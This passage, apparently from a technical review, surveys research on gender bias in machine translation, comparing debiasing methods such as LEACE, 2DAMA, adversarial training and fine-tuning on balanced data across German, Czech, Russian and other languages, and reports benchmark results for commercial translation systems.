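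Keeping job titles whole, as single tokens, did not help much. It added 0.7 points of accuracy in German but lowered accuracy in Spanish and Hebrew, and BLEU fell in all three languages. This is further evidence against the splitting of job titles as the main cause of the bias. But it does not directly test the explanation for Russian, because the model had only a few simple sentences from which to learn the new tokens. The training sentences also used the professions in WinoMT, so the accuracy gains may be smaller for other jobs.

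### An outside test with Ukrainian and Russian

Staliūnaitė and colleagues came closest to replicating the earlier experiment. They applied hard debiasing at the encoder input of OPUS-MT and tested sentences with both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pairings. They call this method the most effective in the earlier experiment, although LEACE in the decoder had gained almost four times as much there. No one seems to have replicated the LEACE result yet.

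| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95 | 68.13 | 84.90 | 84.86 |
| French | 64.27 | 64.79 | 83.56 | 83.55 |
| Ukrainian | 45.34 | 46.12 | 70.79 | 70.79 |
| Russian | 48.57 | 48.42 | 79.37 | 79.36 |

The effects are tiny, as expected if an average gain of 1.5 points on the anti-stereotypical sentences falls to about half that when stereotypical sentences are included. Ukrainian gained the most and Russian lost slightly, although they are closely related and both have three genders. The two-gender languages fall between them, so the number of genders does not predict the outcome here, just as it did not for German and Russian.

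Staliūnaitė and colleagues also drew 128 translations of each sentence from the model's probabilities, which shows small shifts that a single translation would not show. One sentence is about a mechanic who calls to say that "she" has completed a repair. Debiasing raised the number of feminine translations from 43 to 55 in Spanish and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian. The Russian model produced none before or after debiasing.

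In Ukrainian, debiasing appeared to work when the sentence used "she", but not when it used "they". With "they", the original model made the mechanic a man every time and the debiased model used a feminine noun every time, so for this sentence debiasing replaced one default with another. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suspect that the Ukrainian model is less stable because it had less training data.

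They also checked whether the translations vary more when the English leaves the gender open, as they should in an unbiased model. Debiasing brought the French model closer to this ideal but had the opposite effect in Russian. The Russian translations varied more for "they" than for "he" and "she" before debiasing, and less afterward.

### Russian job titles and the scoring

Russian's gaps in feminine job titles also affect these results. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of *vrach* ("doctor"), a masculine noun that Russian speakers also use for women because the feminine *vrachikha* sounds rude. A feminine verb can still show that the doctor is a woman. The OPUS-MT model combined the masculine word for "courier" sometimes with the masculine verb *poblagodaril* ("thanked") and sometimes with the feminine *poblagodarila*. WinoMT checks only the noun, so it counts both versions as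 masculine. An edit that led the model to choose feminine verbs more often would not change the score.

Polish has similar gaps. Kocmi and colleagues identified 16 job and role words in WinoMT, among them "mechanic" and "surgeon", whose feminine forms are missing from a major Polish dictionary. They report that the systems they tested gave these words the correct feminine gender in only 1.5 percent of translations.

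Another obstacle is that the scoring software often cannot determine the gender of Russian job titles. Kocmi and colleagues at first had the same problem with Czech and Polish, where the software failed in 10 to 15 percent of cases. They solved it by listing each job title's forms, and they expect a list would help in Russian too.

With those lists, the best systems tested reached 83.6 percent accuracy in Czech and 71.2 percent in Polish, compared with 47.7 percent in Russian. Like Russian, Czech and Polish have three genders and many case endings, so neither feature rules out translating gender accurately. However, these systems were not debiased, and they differ in many ways besides the target language. Testing debiasing in Czech would be more informative than testing it again in Russian.

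### Models that ignore the pronoun

Debiasing the embedding of "doctor" removes a misleading clue about gender, but the model still has to use the pronoun to get the gender right. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models do this when translating from English to Italian. The study paired WinoMT sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and counted a pair as correct only if the model got the gender right in both.

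OPUS-MT translated only 6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 30 percent for NLLB-200 and 38 percent for mBART, both larger multilingual models. More than four-fifths of OPUS-MT's correct pairs involved jobs associated with women. When the pronoun changed, it sometimes switched the word for a librarian from feminine to masculine, but it rarely switched the word for a mechanic from masculine to feminine. Its accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences about women was 9 percent.

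If the German, Hebrew and Russian models similarly ignore pronouns, that would explain why debiasing the encoder helps so little. Without the stereotype, a model that ignores "she" falls back on the more common form, which is nearly always the masculine. The problem also occurs in Italian, which has no neuter, so it does not depend on a third gender. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* acknowledges that translation systems also need to get better at working out whom a pronoun refers to, which the paper does not examine.

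Making a model larger does not solve this problem on its own. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, ran the same test on three language models with 7 billion parameters each. The general-purpose Llama 2 got 13 percent of pairs right. TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text, including translations, got 12 percent. TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow translation instructions, got 37 percent, about the same as the much older mBART. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

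## Removing gender bias inside large language models that translate

Researchers have begun to edit the inner layers of large language models that translate, instead of their embedding tables. The main experiment used ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. The edit reduced stereotyping in German, Czech and Russian, but the model's preference for masculine forms grew in Czech and Russian. All three languages have three genders, so the experiment cannot show whether a third gender makes debiasing harder.

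### From the embedding table to the inner layers

A language model's internal vectors depend on context, unlike the vectors in an embedding table. When the model is about to write the German word for "doctor", its internal vector reflects the whole English sentence. That vector can contain both the model's association of doctors with men and information from the pronoun "she" that this doctor is a woman. A useful edit has to remove the association without removing the information from the pronoun.

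Editing the inner layers also avoids two problems with editing embedding tables. First, models like ALMA-R have no separate encoder and decoder, so all their languages share one input table, and an edit meant for one language can affect another. Second, a word split into several tokens has no single embedding to edit. This matters less in the inner layers, because the model has already processed all of the word's tokens by the time it generates a German article.

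### Adversarial training

An intermediate step was to leave the vectors alone and change how a translation model learns. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum fine-tuned T5, an encoder-decoder model with 220 million parameters, to translate from English into German and French. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict a gender score from the encoder's output, while the translation model learned to make this difficult. If *L*_P is the translation loss and *L*_A the adversary's loss, each training step moves the model's weights against

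∇*L*_P − proj(∇*L*_P) − *α*∇*L*_A,

where proj(∇*L*_P) is the part of the translation gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it keeps the translation model from helping the adversary by accident. The last term makes the adversary's predictions worse, and *α* controls how strongly.

Fleisig and Fellbaum tried two gender scores. One was the sentence's projection on a gender direction, estimated from ten male-female word pairs. The other was simply 1 for a sentence with a feminine pronoun, −1 for one with a masculine pronoun and 0 for one with both. These were the results on WinoMT, with BLEU measured on other texts:

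| | BLEU | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, baseline | 28.4 | 53.7 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| German, gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| German, pronoun score | 29.9 | 78.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| French, baseline | 30.7 | 53.5 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| French, gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| French, pronoun score | 33.0 | 62.9 | 4.8 | 14.9 |

With the gender direction, ΔG fell by 91 percent in German and 86 percent in French. (The abstract swaps these two percentages.) German ΔS rose from 1.5 to 7.3, but it was small at first because the baseline was strongly biased toward masculine forms. Accuracy rose by 19 points, so the model must have improved on anti-stereotypical sentences too.

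Fleisig and Fellbaum suggest that the German neuter might explain why the two scores ranked differently in German and French. Yet German gained more than French with both scores, in accuracy and in ΔG, so the neuter was evidently not a major obstacle. They also tried Czech, with about a tenth of the data, but had problems with translation quality and published no figures. They masked the pronouns in the English training sentences, but the paper does not specify whether they did the same for the baseline, which leaves some uncertainty about all the gains.

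### Stereotypes and factual gender

The ALMA-R experiment comes from Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose method, 2DAMA, aims to erase stereotypes while keeping factual gender. In "The salesperson laughed because", nothing indicates the salesperson's gender, so the model should give "he" and "she" about equal probability. In "The king laughed because", "he" should still be more likely.

The method edits the feed-forward networks. Each layer of a language model first uses attention to bring in information from other words, and then a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. 2DAMA changes the weights of that network in four steps:

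1. Give the model sentences about 219 occupations that have no factual gender but that English-speaking annotators associated with men or women. With 11 sentence templates, this makes 2,409 prompts per language. A German prompt asks for a translation of "The salesperson is not working today" and stops where the model has to choose between *Der* and *Die*.
2. Record the vector *u* that enters the feed-forward network, and search for the output vector *v* that would make a given article as likely as possible.
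3. Compute a new weight matrix that keeps the network's output as close as possible to *v*, on condition that the output has no covariance with the gender signal.
4. Replace the old weights with the new matrix.

If *S* is the original matrix, the new one is

(*I* − *W*⁺ *P* *W*) *S*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and the expression in brackets is the LEACE edit, here applied to the network's output. The proof assumes that *S* is already the best linear predictor of *v* from *u*, which is only approximately true of a trained network.

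Here the label is a vector with thousands of entries rather than a two-way choice, so the LEACE edit can remove hundreds of directions. The number of directions is determined from the data, whereas an earlier version of the method, DAMA, required the user to set it in advance, at 512 for a model of this size.

Limisiewicz and colleagues find the directions to keep by putting 13 pairs of gendered words, such as "king" and "queen", into the same templates. These words are male or female by definition. In WinoMT, the gender comes from a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence, and the model has to link that pronoun to the right person. Protecting the difference between "king" and "queen" may therefore not protect the information that WinoMT tests.

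### A contradictory threshold rule

A threshold *t* determines which directions the method keeps, but the paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. In the text, the method deletes a direction if its correlation with factual gender is *t* times higher than its correlation with stereotypes. Taken literally, this rule would delete the directions the method is meant to protect. The caption of the accompanying figure gives the opposite rule, that the method keeps a direction if its link to stereotypes is below the threshold.

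The most plausible reading is that the method keeps a direction if its stereotype signal is less than *t* times its factual signal. At *t* = 0.05, the factual signal must be more than 20 times as strong as the stereotype signal, while at *t* = 1 it need only be stronger. This fits the observation by Limisiewicz and colleagues that a higher *t* preserves more factual gender. The contradiction appears in both their January 2025 preprint and the version published that October.

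With *t* = 0.05, the edit deleted between 304 and 782 directions in each layer of Llama 2, a general language model of the same size, and kept only 12 to 22. This removed about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender.

### What the threshold protects in English

Limisiewicz and colleagues first tested the method on English prompts with occupations they had not used for the edit. They modeled the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as

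p(he) − p(she) = *a*ₛ *x*ₛ + *a*_f *x*_f + *b*,

where *x*ₛ and *x*_f are human ratings of how stereotypically and how factually male a word is. The coefficient *a*ₛ should be small and *a*_f large.

| | Llama 2 13B, *a*ₛ | Llama 2 13B, *a*_f | Llama 3 8B, *a*ₛ | Llama 3 8B, *a*_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| LEACE edit without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.084 | 0.157 |
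| 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In Llama 2, protecting factual gender raised *a*_f by 30 percent and *a*ₛ by 21 percent, compared with the unprotected edit. In Llama 3, it raised *a*_f by 33 percent but *a*ₛ by 67 percent. The protection therefore works partly by weakening the whole edit, and it separates the two signals imperfectly. According to the paper, this overlap is the method's main drawback, and the models may have learned it from text in which the distinction is often vague.

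### German and Czech

ALMA-R is a version of Llama 2 that its developers fine-tuned to translate between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Russian, Icelandic and Chinese. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 11 of its feed-forward networks, starting about two-thirds of the way up. They used German prompts to edit the model for German and Czech prompts to edit it for Czech, with these results on WinoMT:

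| | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| LEACE edit without protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

At *t* = 0.05, the German model became less stereotyped, and the gap between men and women hardly changed. In Czech, the stereotype gap fell by 8.3 points, but the gap in favor of men grew by 12.5.

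The Czech result could mean that the model defaulted to masculine forms, which would lower ΔS and raise ΔG. Overall accuracy would help distinguish this from real progress, but the paper reports only the two gaps.

Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend *t* = 1 for reducing the gap between men and women. In Czech this works better than *t* = 0.05, but the gap is still more than three times the original. In German it overshoots, with a score of −10.1. The model now does better on women than on men, and the gap is wider than the original gap in favor of men.

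They also tested the model on BUG, a collection of naturally occurring sentences. With *t* = 0.05, German ΔS fell from 7.8 to 4.4 and ΔG from 32.5 to 27.8. Czech ΔS fell from 11.7 to 4.5, while ΔG rose from 9.2 to 11.0. This side effect in Czech was much smaller than on the artificial sentences in WinoMT.

The paper suggests that German did better overall because the German prompts were better. Both languages have the same number of genders, so that number cannot explain the difference.

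### Prompts in one language, effects in another

Limisiewicz and colleagues made no Russian prompts. They tested Russian only to see whether an edit computed from other languages would carry over, and published these figures for *t* = 0.05:

| Language of the prompts | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG | Russian ΔS | Russian ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 25.7 |
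| English | 28.5 | 11.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 4.0 | 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 23.2 | 1.3 | 33.4 |

Stereotyping fell in every language with every set of prompts, so the model evidently represents some of it in a form its languages share. But Russian ΔG, the gap between men and women, rose above 31 in every case, and it was largest for the edit with the smallest stereotype gap, 1.3 points. As in Czech, this would fit a model that translates more people as masculine.

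The paper recommends prompting in the target language to control ΔG. Its figures support this for German but not for Czech, where English prompts led to a much smaller gap (7.9) than Czech prompts (14.6).

This table's results also differ from the previous table's for the same experiments. With German prompts and *t* = 0.05, German ΔS is 14.4 in this table and 22.6 in the previous one. The Czech figures also differ (17.2 and 18.0), but the ΔG values match. Both discrepancies remain in the published version. The edit therefore reduced stereotyping in German by either a quarter or a half, and nothing in the paper indicates which is right.

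Both the list of occupations and WinoMT use stereotypes from the English-speaking world. Limisiewicz and colleagues pointed out in the preprint that doctors may be less strongly associated with men in Slavic and Baltic languages, or may even be associated with women. In 2021, women made up over 70 percent of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, compared with 36 percent in the United States. A model with a low ΔS in Czech or Russian no longer follows American stereotypes, but it might still follow local ones.

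### The cost in translation quality

Translation into German and Czech became somewhat worse. At *t* = 0.05, the COMET score fell from 86.7 to 85.1 for German and from 89.7 to 88.5 for Czech. The chrF score, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference, fell from 58.1 to 54.8 for German and from 53.8 to 49.9 for Czech. For translation from German or Czech into English, COMET fell by only 0.1 points and chrF by at most 0.5.

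Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that some of the loss may be an artifact, because test texts that mention more men than women favor a biased model. This can hardly explain the whole loss, since the gender of job titles has little effect on scores for general texts. A loss of three or four chrF points probably includes other changes to the translations, some of which could be agreement errors, such as a wrong article before *Messer* ("knife"). Nobody has counted such errors, although counting them would directly show whether debiasing damages grammatical gender.

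### Two articles out of three

The German prompts contrast masculine with feminine articles and leave out *das*. The Czech ones contrast *ten* with *ta* ("that") and *byl* with *byla* ("was"), without the neuter forms *to* and *bylo*. Omitting the neuter makes sense for occupation nouns, which are rarely neuter, but it makes 2DAMA a two-class method.

The German prompts account for the ambiguity of the articles. *Der* is the masculine option in five of the eleven templates, as in "The salesperson was fired", and the feminine option in three, as in "I answered the salesperson", so the edit cannot treat *der* as simply male. However, the masculine options in the dative and genitive templates, *dem* and *des*, are also the neuter forms, so an edit that changes their probability could affect neuter nouns too.

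ALMA-R also cannot provide a comparison with two-gender languages. Besides English, it covers four languages with three genders (German, Czech, Russian and Icelandic) and one with no grammatical gender (Chinese). Running 2DAMA on a model that also translates into a two-gender language such as Spanish or Italian would be a fairer test of the third gender's effect.

### Where the model reads the pronoun

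An edit to the upper layers can improve translation only if the model has already linked the pronoun to the person it refers to. In their 2026 study of Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct, Manna and colleagues looked for where this happens in translation from English to Italian. They measured each model's attention to the English pronoun as it generated the Italian job title. They used only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly with both "he" and "she", and focused on "she", which received more attention.

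Attention to the pronoun was strongest in layers 8 to 20 of 32, especially in two of the 32 attention heads in layer 15. When the model wrote the word for the other person in the sentence, the same heads gave the pronoun an attention weight of at most 0.04. The heads therefore seem to help link the pronoun to the right person. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether the translations changed.

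Like ALMA-R, the two Tower models derive from Llama 2. If ALMA-R extracts information from pronouns at a similar depth to the Tower models, 2DAMA mostly edits the layers after that point. The edit would then affect how ALMA-R uses this information rather than whether it extracts it.

A model can attend more to a pronoun without translating gender more accurately. In one of the two attention heads, attention to "she" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 after the multilingual training that produced TowerBase, but accuracy for women stayed at about 23 percent. In the instruction-trained TowerInstruct, attention rose only slightly further, to 0.19, but accuracy for women rose to 52 percent. Accuracy for men fell from 78 to 73 percent.

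Manna and colleagues also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to measure which gender the models choose when the pronoun gives no clue. Llama 2 and TowerBase chose a masculine job title about 85 percent of the time, and TowerInstruct 75 percent. So instruction training weakened the masculine default and also helped the model follow the pronoun. 2DAMA, by contrast, may have strengthened the default in Czech and Russian, though the comparison is loose because the target languages and models differ.

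### Neurons, steering and reranking

Two editing studies from 2026 used newer techniques, but only in English. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward networks of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or gender-neutral sentences. The researchers then asked the models to rewrite a sentence in one of these forms with the neurons for the other two switched off. They report that this controlled gender more precisely than two existing methods.

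Most of these neurons were in the first three layers, far below both the layers that 2DAMA edits and the layers where the Tower models attend to the pronoun. The findings need not conflict, because recognizing "she" as a feminine word is simpler than working out whom it refers to. The method already handles three categories, but its gender-neutral category covers forms such as "they", not the grammatical neuter. A German version would need both a neuter category for nouns like *Messer* and a gender-neutral one for forms like *Lehrer:in*.

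Simai and colleagues steered Llama 2 toward the opposite gender by changing its internal vector just before the output. As with static word vectors, changing the model's behavior was easier than removing the gender information. Adding a fixed vector, the usual technique, made the model favor words of the requested gender in 92.6 percent of cases, but a classifier could still recover the original gender 99.3 percent of the time, up from 78.1 percent before the edit. Their own method succeeded in 99.2 percent of cases and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 63.3 percent, but accuracy in recovering the person's profession fell by 6.7 points.

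A program can also correct translations without changing the model. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes one that generates several Hindi translations and picks one using scores for quality and for how well it preserves the gender in the English. Hindi has only two genders, and in one common past-tense construction the verb does not agree with its subject, so the translation can lose the gender. A second version of the program therefore allows an added word for "man" or "woman" where the grammar would not show the gender. A similar program might help with Russian job titles such as *vrach* ("doctor") by favoring translations in which the verb shows the person's gender.

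## Retraining on balanced data, and the record of systems in use

Fine-tuning whole translation models on 388 gender-balanced sentences raised their WinoMT accuracy by 14 to 19 points, several times the gain from editing word vectors. The method worked about as well in German, which has three genders, as in Spanish, which has two. Tests of translation systems in use, from 2019 to 2026, found a bias toward masculine forms in both two-gender and three-gender languages.

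### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne put 194 professions into one template, once with "his" and once with "her", as in "The engineer finished her work". They paired the sentences with German, Spanish and Hebrew translations and continued training three finished models on them. This extra training took minutes on a single graphics processor.

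A network that trains on such a narrow set starts to lose its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to stop early, and Saunders and Byrne stopped when BLEU on a separate set of sentences had dropped by 5 percent. Another is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the training loss *L*:

*L*′ = *L* + *λ* Σⱼ *F*ⱼ (*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ⱼ⁰)².

Here *θ*ⱼ⁰ is the value of parameter *j* before fine-tuning, *F*ⱼ estimates how much the original model's performance depends on that parameter, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The parameters that matter most for ordinary translation therefore change least.

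The third remedy, lattice rescoring, uses both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model translates the sentence. A program then lists the forms of each word in other genders, such as *die* beside *der* and *Ärztin* beside *Arzt*, and the fine-tuned model picks the best combination. This model can change only the gender of words, so its forgetting does little harm to the translation.

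| | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 42.7 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 78.3 | 40.8 | 68.6 | 26.7 | 65.7 | 22.9 |
| Fine-tuned without WinoMT professions | 71.2 | 40.6 | 64.1 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuned to convergence | 85.3 | 36.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 | 72.6 | 22.5 |
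| Fine-tuned with EWC | 74.2 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 27.2 | 65.2 | 23.3 |
| Original, rescored by the converged model | 81.7 | 42.5 | 68.4 | 27.7 | 63.8 | 23.6 |

Rescoring gave the best balance in German, raising accuracy by 21.6 points and lowering BLEU by 0.2. It preserved less of the gain in Hebrew. Saunders and Byrne attribute this to the weak original model, which was trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs, compared with 17.5 million for German. Rescoring cannot help if the first translation contains no form of the right job title.

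The row without WinoMT professions comes from a training set that omits every profession in the test and fills the gaps with sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work". German accuracy still rose by 11 points, so the model had learned more than how to translate particular job titles.

However, the model may not have learned to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each training sentence mentions only one person, so a model could learn to use feminine forms for everybody whenever "her" appears. WinoMT would not detect this mistake, because it checks only the gender of the person the pronoun refers to.

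### Comparison with the vector edits

These gains are for all of WinoMT, while *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* reported results only for anti-stereotypical sentences and used other models. The two can be compared roughly by using ΔS, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. With EWC, German accuracy rose by 14.1 points and ΔS shrank by 5.0, so accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences rose by about 14.1 + 2.5, or 17 points, if sentences without a stereotype improved by about the average. The same calculation gives 23 points for Spanish and 14 or 15 for Hebrew. The largest gains from hard debiasing or INLP were 4.2 points in German and 2.8 in Hebrew, and LEACE in the decoder gained 5.7 on average. The 2DAMA experiment can't be included in this comparison because it reported only ΔS and ΔG.

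The experiment in which Eluz and colleagues trained only the embedding table is easier to compare, since it also used short balanced sentences and the whole of WinoMT. It gained 2 to 5 points, while models in which all parameters were trained, with early stopping, gained 14 to 19. One likely reason is that Eluz and colleagues froze the layers that connect a pronoun with a person. The position of the pronoun may also matter. It comes first in "She is the engineer", but in "The engineer finished her work", as in most WinoMT sentences, the model has to use a later pronoun to choose the German article.

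Fine-tuning on more natural text produced smaller gains. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, collected 54,000 English–Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. Their best fine-tuned model reached 49.8 percent on WinoMT, compared with 47.3 for a model trained on the same text in a single stage. Accuracy rose from 56.2 to 66.3 percent on stereotypical sentences and from 39.0 to 44.5 on anti-stereotypical ones, but a model trained without the biographies scored 44.3 on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

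In word vectors trained on the biographies, the average absolute cosine similarity between profession words and the gender direction was 0.10, compared with 0.23 in vectors trained on European Parliament debates. The two corpora differ greatly in size and vocabulary, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Although the biographies produced less biased vectors, they hardly improved translations about women in stereotypically male jobs.

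### What the vectors learn from

Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, counted words in a 5 percent sample of an English–German training corpus. *Arzt* occurred 853 times and *Ärztin* 35 times, a ratio of about 24 to 1. (The paper's text gives the ratio as 38 to 1, which its table does not support.) In 2014, 45.5 percent of doctors in Germany were women. Part of the imbalance comes from the generic use of *Arzt* for doctors of either sex, but a model is given only the word. Masculine forms also outnumbered feminine ones for engineers (451 to 6) and teachers (1,125 to 147), but not for nurses (7 to 64).

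The counts also show a problem with the word pairs that define a German gender direction. *Frau* occurred twice as often as *Mann*, because it is also a title. Where the German had *Frau*, the English had "woman" in only 20 percent of cases, "Mrs" in 24 percent and "wife" in 12 percent. The difference between the vectors for *Mann* and *Frau* therefore probably includes some of the difference between a noun and a title.

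The bias extends beyond jobs. The adjectives that most often modified "girl" included "naked" and "hot", presumably because some of the text came from web pages. Hard debiasing with a list of professions would leave such associations in place.

### Balancing the corpus before training

If skewed text causes the bias, one might correct the text first. Tomalin and colleagues calculated that one person who spent five seconds on each sentence would need five and a half years without a break, so they tried three automatic methods:

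- Downsampling drops every gendered sentence pair unless its English side has equal numbers of male and female words.
- Upsampling repeats sentences that reduce the imbalance until the totals match.
- Counterfactual augmentation swaps the gendered words in English sentences, has the existing model translate the results, and adds the new pairs to the corpus.

They trained a new model on each version:

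| Training data | Sentence pairs | BLEU | Accuracy | Masculine forms per feminine form | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 million | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 18.6 |
| Downsampled | 15.5 million | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 | 39.8 |
| Upsampled | 18.1 million | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Counterfactual | 18.6 million | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 | 19.0 |

Downsampling doubled the preference for masculine forms because a corpus balanced in English can still be unbalanced in German. For example, "Engineers say" contains no gendered English word, so it stays in the corpus even though its German translation, *Ingenieure sagen*, is masculine. Downsampling also discards some of the rare sentences with feminine forms. The counterfactual method uses a biased model to translate sentences about women, so it passes on some of that model's errors.

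Tomalin and colleagues, who include Saunders and Byrne, conclude that developers should train on all the data and adapt the model afterward. Their paper adds evidence against rebalancing, but it does not replicate the fine-tuning result, because its German figures for adaptation are the same as those in Saunders and Byrne's own paper.

### Commercial systems in 2019 and 2020

Stanovsky and colleagues ran WinoMT on Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN in 2019, though Amazon offered no Ukrainian. A year later, Kocmi and colleagues tested four online systems whose names the organizers of the WMT translation competition had withheld. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy:

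| Target language | Genders | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3 | 48.6–74.1 | 62.2–74.5 |
| Czech | 3 | – | 56.9–72.2 |
| Polish | 3 | – | 53.7–67.3 |
| Russian | 3 | 36.8–39.7 | 37.8–47.7 |
| Ukrainian | 3 | 28.9–41.3 | – |
| Spanish | 2 | 45.6–59.4 | – |
| Italian | 2 | 38.9–42.4 | – |

Three-gender languages have both the highest and the lowest scores, and Italian scores barely above Russian. Microsoft had the top German score in 2019, with a ΔG of zero but a ΔS of 30.2. Equal scores for men and women are therefore poor evidence that a translation system uses the pronoun.

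Stanovsky and colleagues also added "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. Google's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 percent in Ukrainian. This suggests that gaps in Russian vocabulary and scoring errors were not the whole problem, because the system had feminine forms it wasn't using. The method is useless in practice, since someone must already know whom the pronoun refers to.

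Outsiders could correct many of these errors without access to the systems. Saunders and Byrne applied their rescoring method to the published 2019 translations. The four German scores rose from between 48.6 and 74.1 to between 78.4 and 82.0. The Spanish scores rose to between 65.8 and 71.1, and the Hebrew scores to between 62.5 and 64.6.

### The masculine default in newer tests

Later tests found the same preference for masculine forms, but they used different test material, so their scores are not directly comparable with the WinoMT scores. *Building Bridges* (2024) tested DeepL and Google Translate on 115 English nouns, translated into German one at a time and without context. DeepL gave 108 masculine translations and Google Translate 107, and each gave one gender-neutral word.

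Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, tested translation systems and language models on English sentences that don't specify a person's gender. Translations into Greek, German and Spanish still defaulted to male forms, and most of the exceptions to this default were in Dutch. The default therefore seems to depend on whether a language has separate masculine and feminine classes, which Dutch lacks, rather than on whether it has a neuter.

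The scores for Russian remain hard to interpret because some job titles have no feminine form in polite use. Staliūnaitė and colleagues added labels for these professions to WinoMT.

Explicit gender in the source does not solve the problem either. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested five commercial translators, including DeepL and Google Translate, with German as the source language. Most were biased, even though a German noun such as *Ärztin* ("female doctor") shows the doctor's sex without a pronoun to trace.

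In March 2026, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez reported in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* that more recent systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, also show a systematic preference for masculine forms when translating from Basque into Spanish and French. The study included no target language with three genders.

### Gender-neutral translation and the neuter

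Some newer tests check whether a system can leave a person's gender open when the English does. In principle, a neuter form could help. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, examined how 21 systems translated adjectives describing people into Icelandic, Czech and Spanish. They compared sentences that reveal a person's gender with near-identical ones that do not, such as "I'm stubborn" when the speaker is unknown.

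When the ambiguity came from "I" or "you", no system changed its share of neutral translations by more than three percentage points. Most simply used more masculine forms. Singular "they" had more effect, but only on five systems:

- Claude 3.5 raised its share of neutral Icelandic translations from 22 to 40 percent, mainly by writing both endings, as in *huglítil(l)* ("timid").
- Aya23 went from 30 to 38 percent in Icelandic. Neuter adjectives accounted for more than half of the increase.
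- Three systems went from about 20 percent to between 26 and 28 percent in Czech, mostly by choosing adjectives with the same form for men and women.

Aya23 was therefore the only one of the 21 systems to shift noticeably toward the neuter. This could be correct in Icelandic, where the non-binary pronoun *hán* takes neuter adjectives. But Aya23 also used far more masculine than feminine forms when the gender was known, so some of its neuters may be agreement errors. No system changed its Spanish translations in response to "they". Having a third gender did not prevent neutral translation here, but it helped little. Friðriksdóttir, who tested 17 of the Icelandic systems from the same competition, also found that singular "they" caused difficulties.

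*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) used full sentences from European Parliament debates, with 1,500 for each of German, Greek, Italian and Spanish. Half of the sentences reveal the gender and half leave it open. Five open models had to label each sentence as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The models labelled the sentences well, with F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.94, but translated them less well. They usually got gendered sentences right, but often labelled a sentence "neutral" and then used masculine or feminine forms in the translation.

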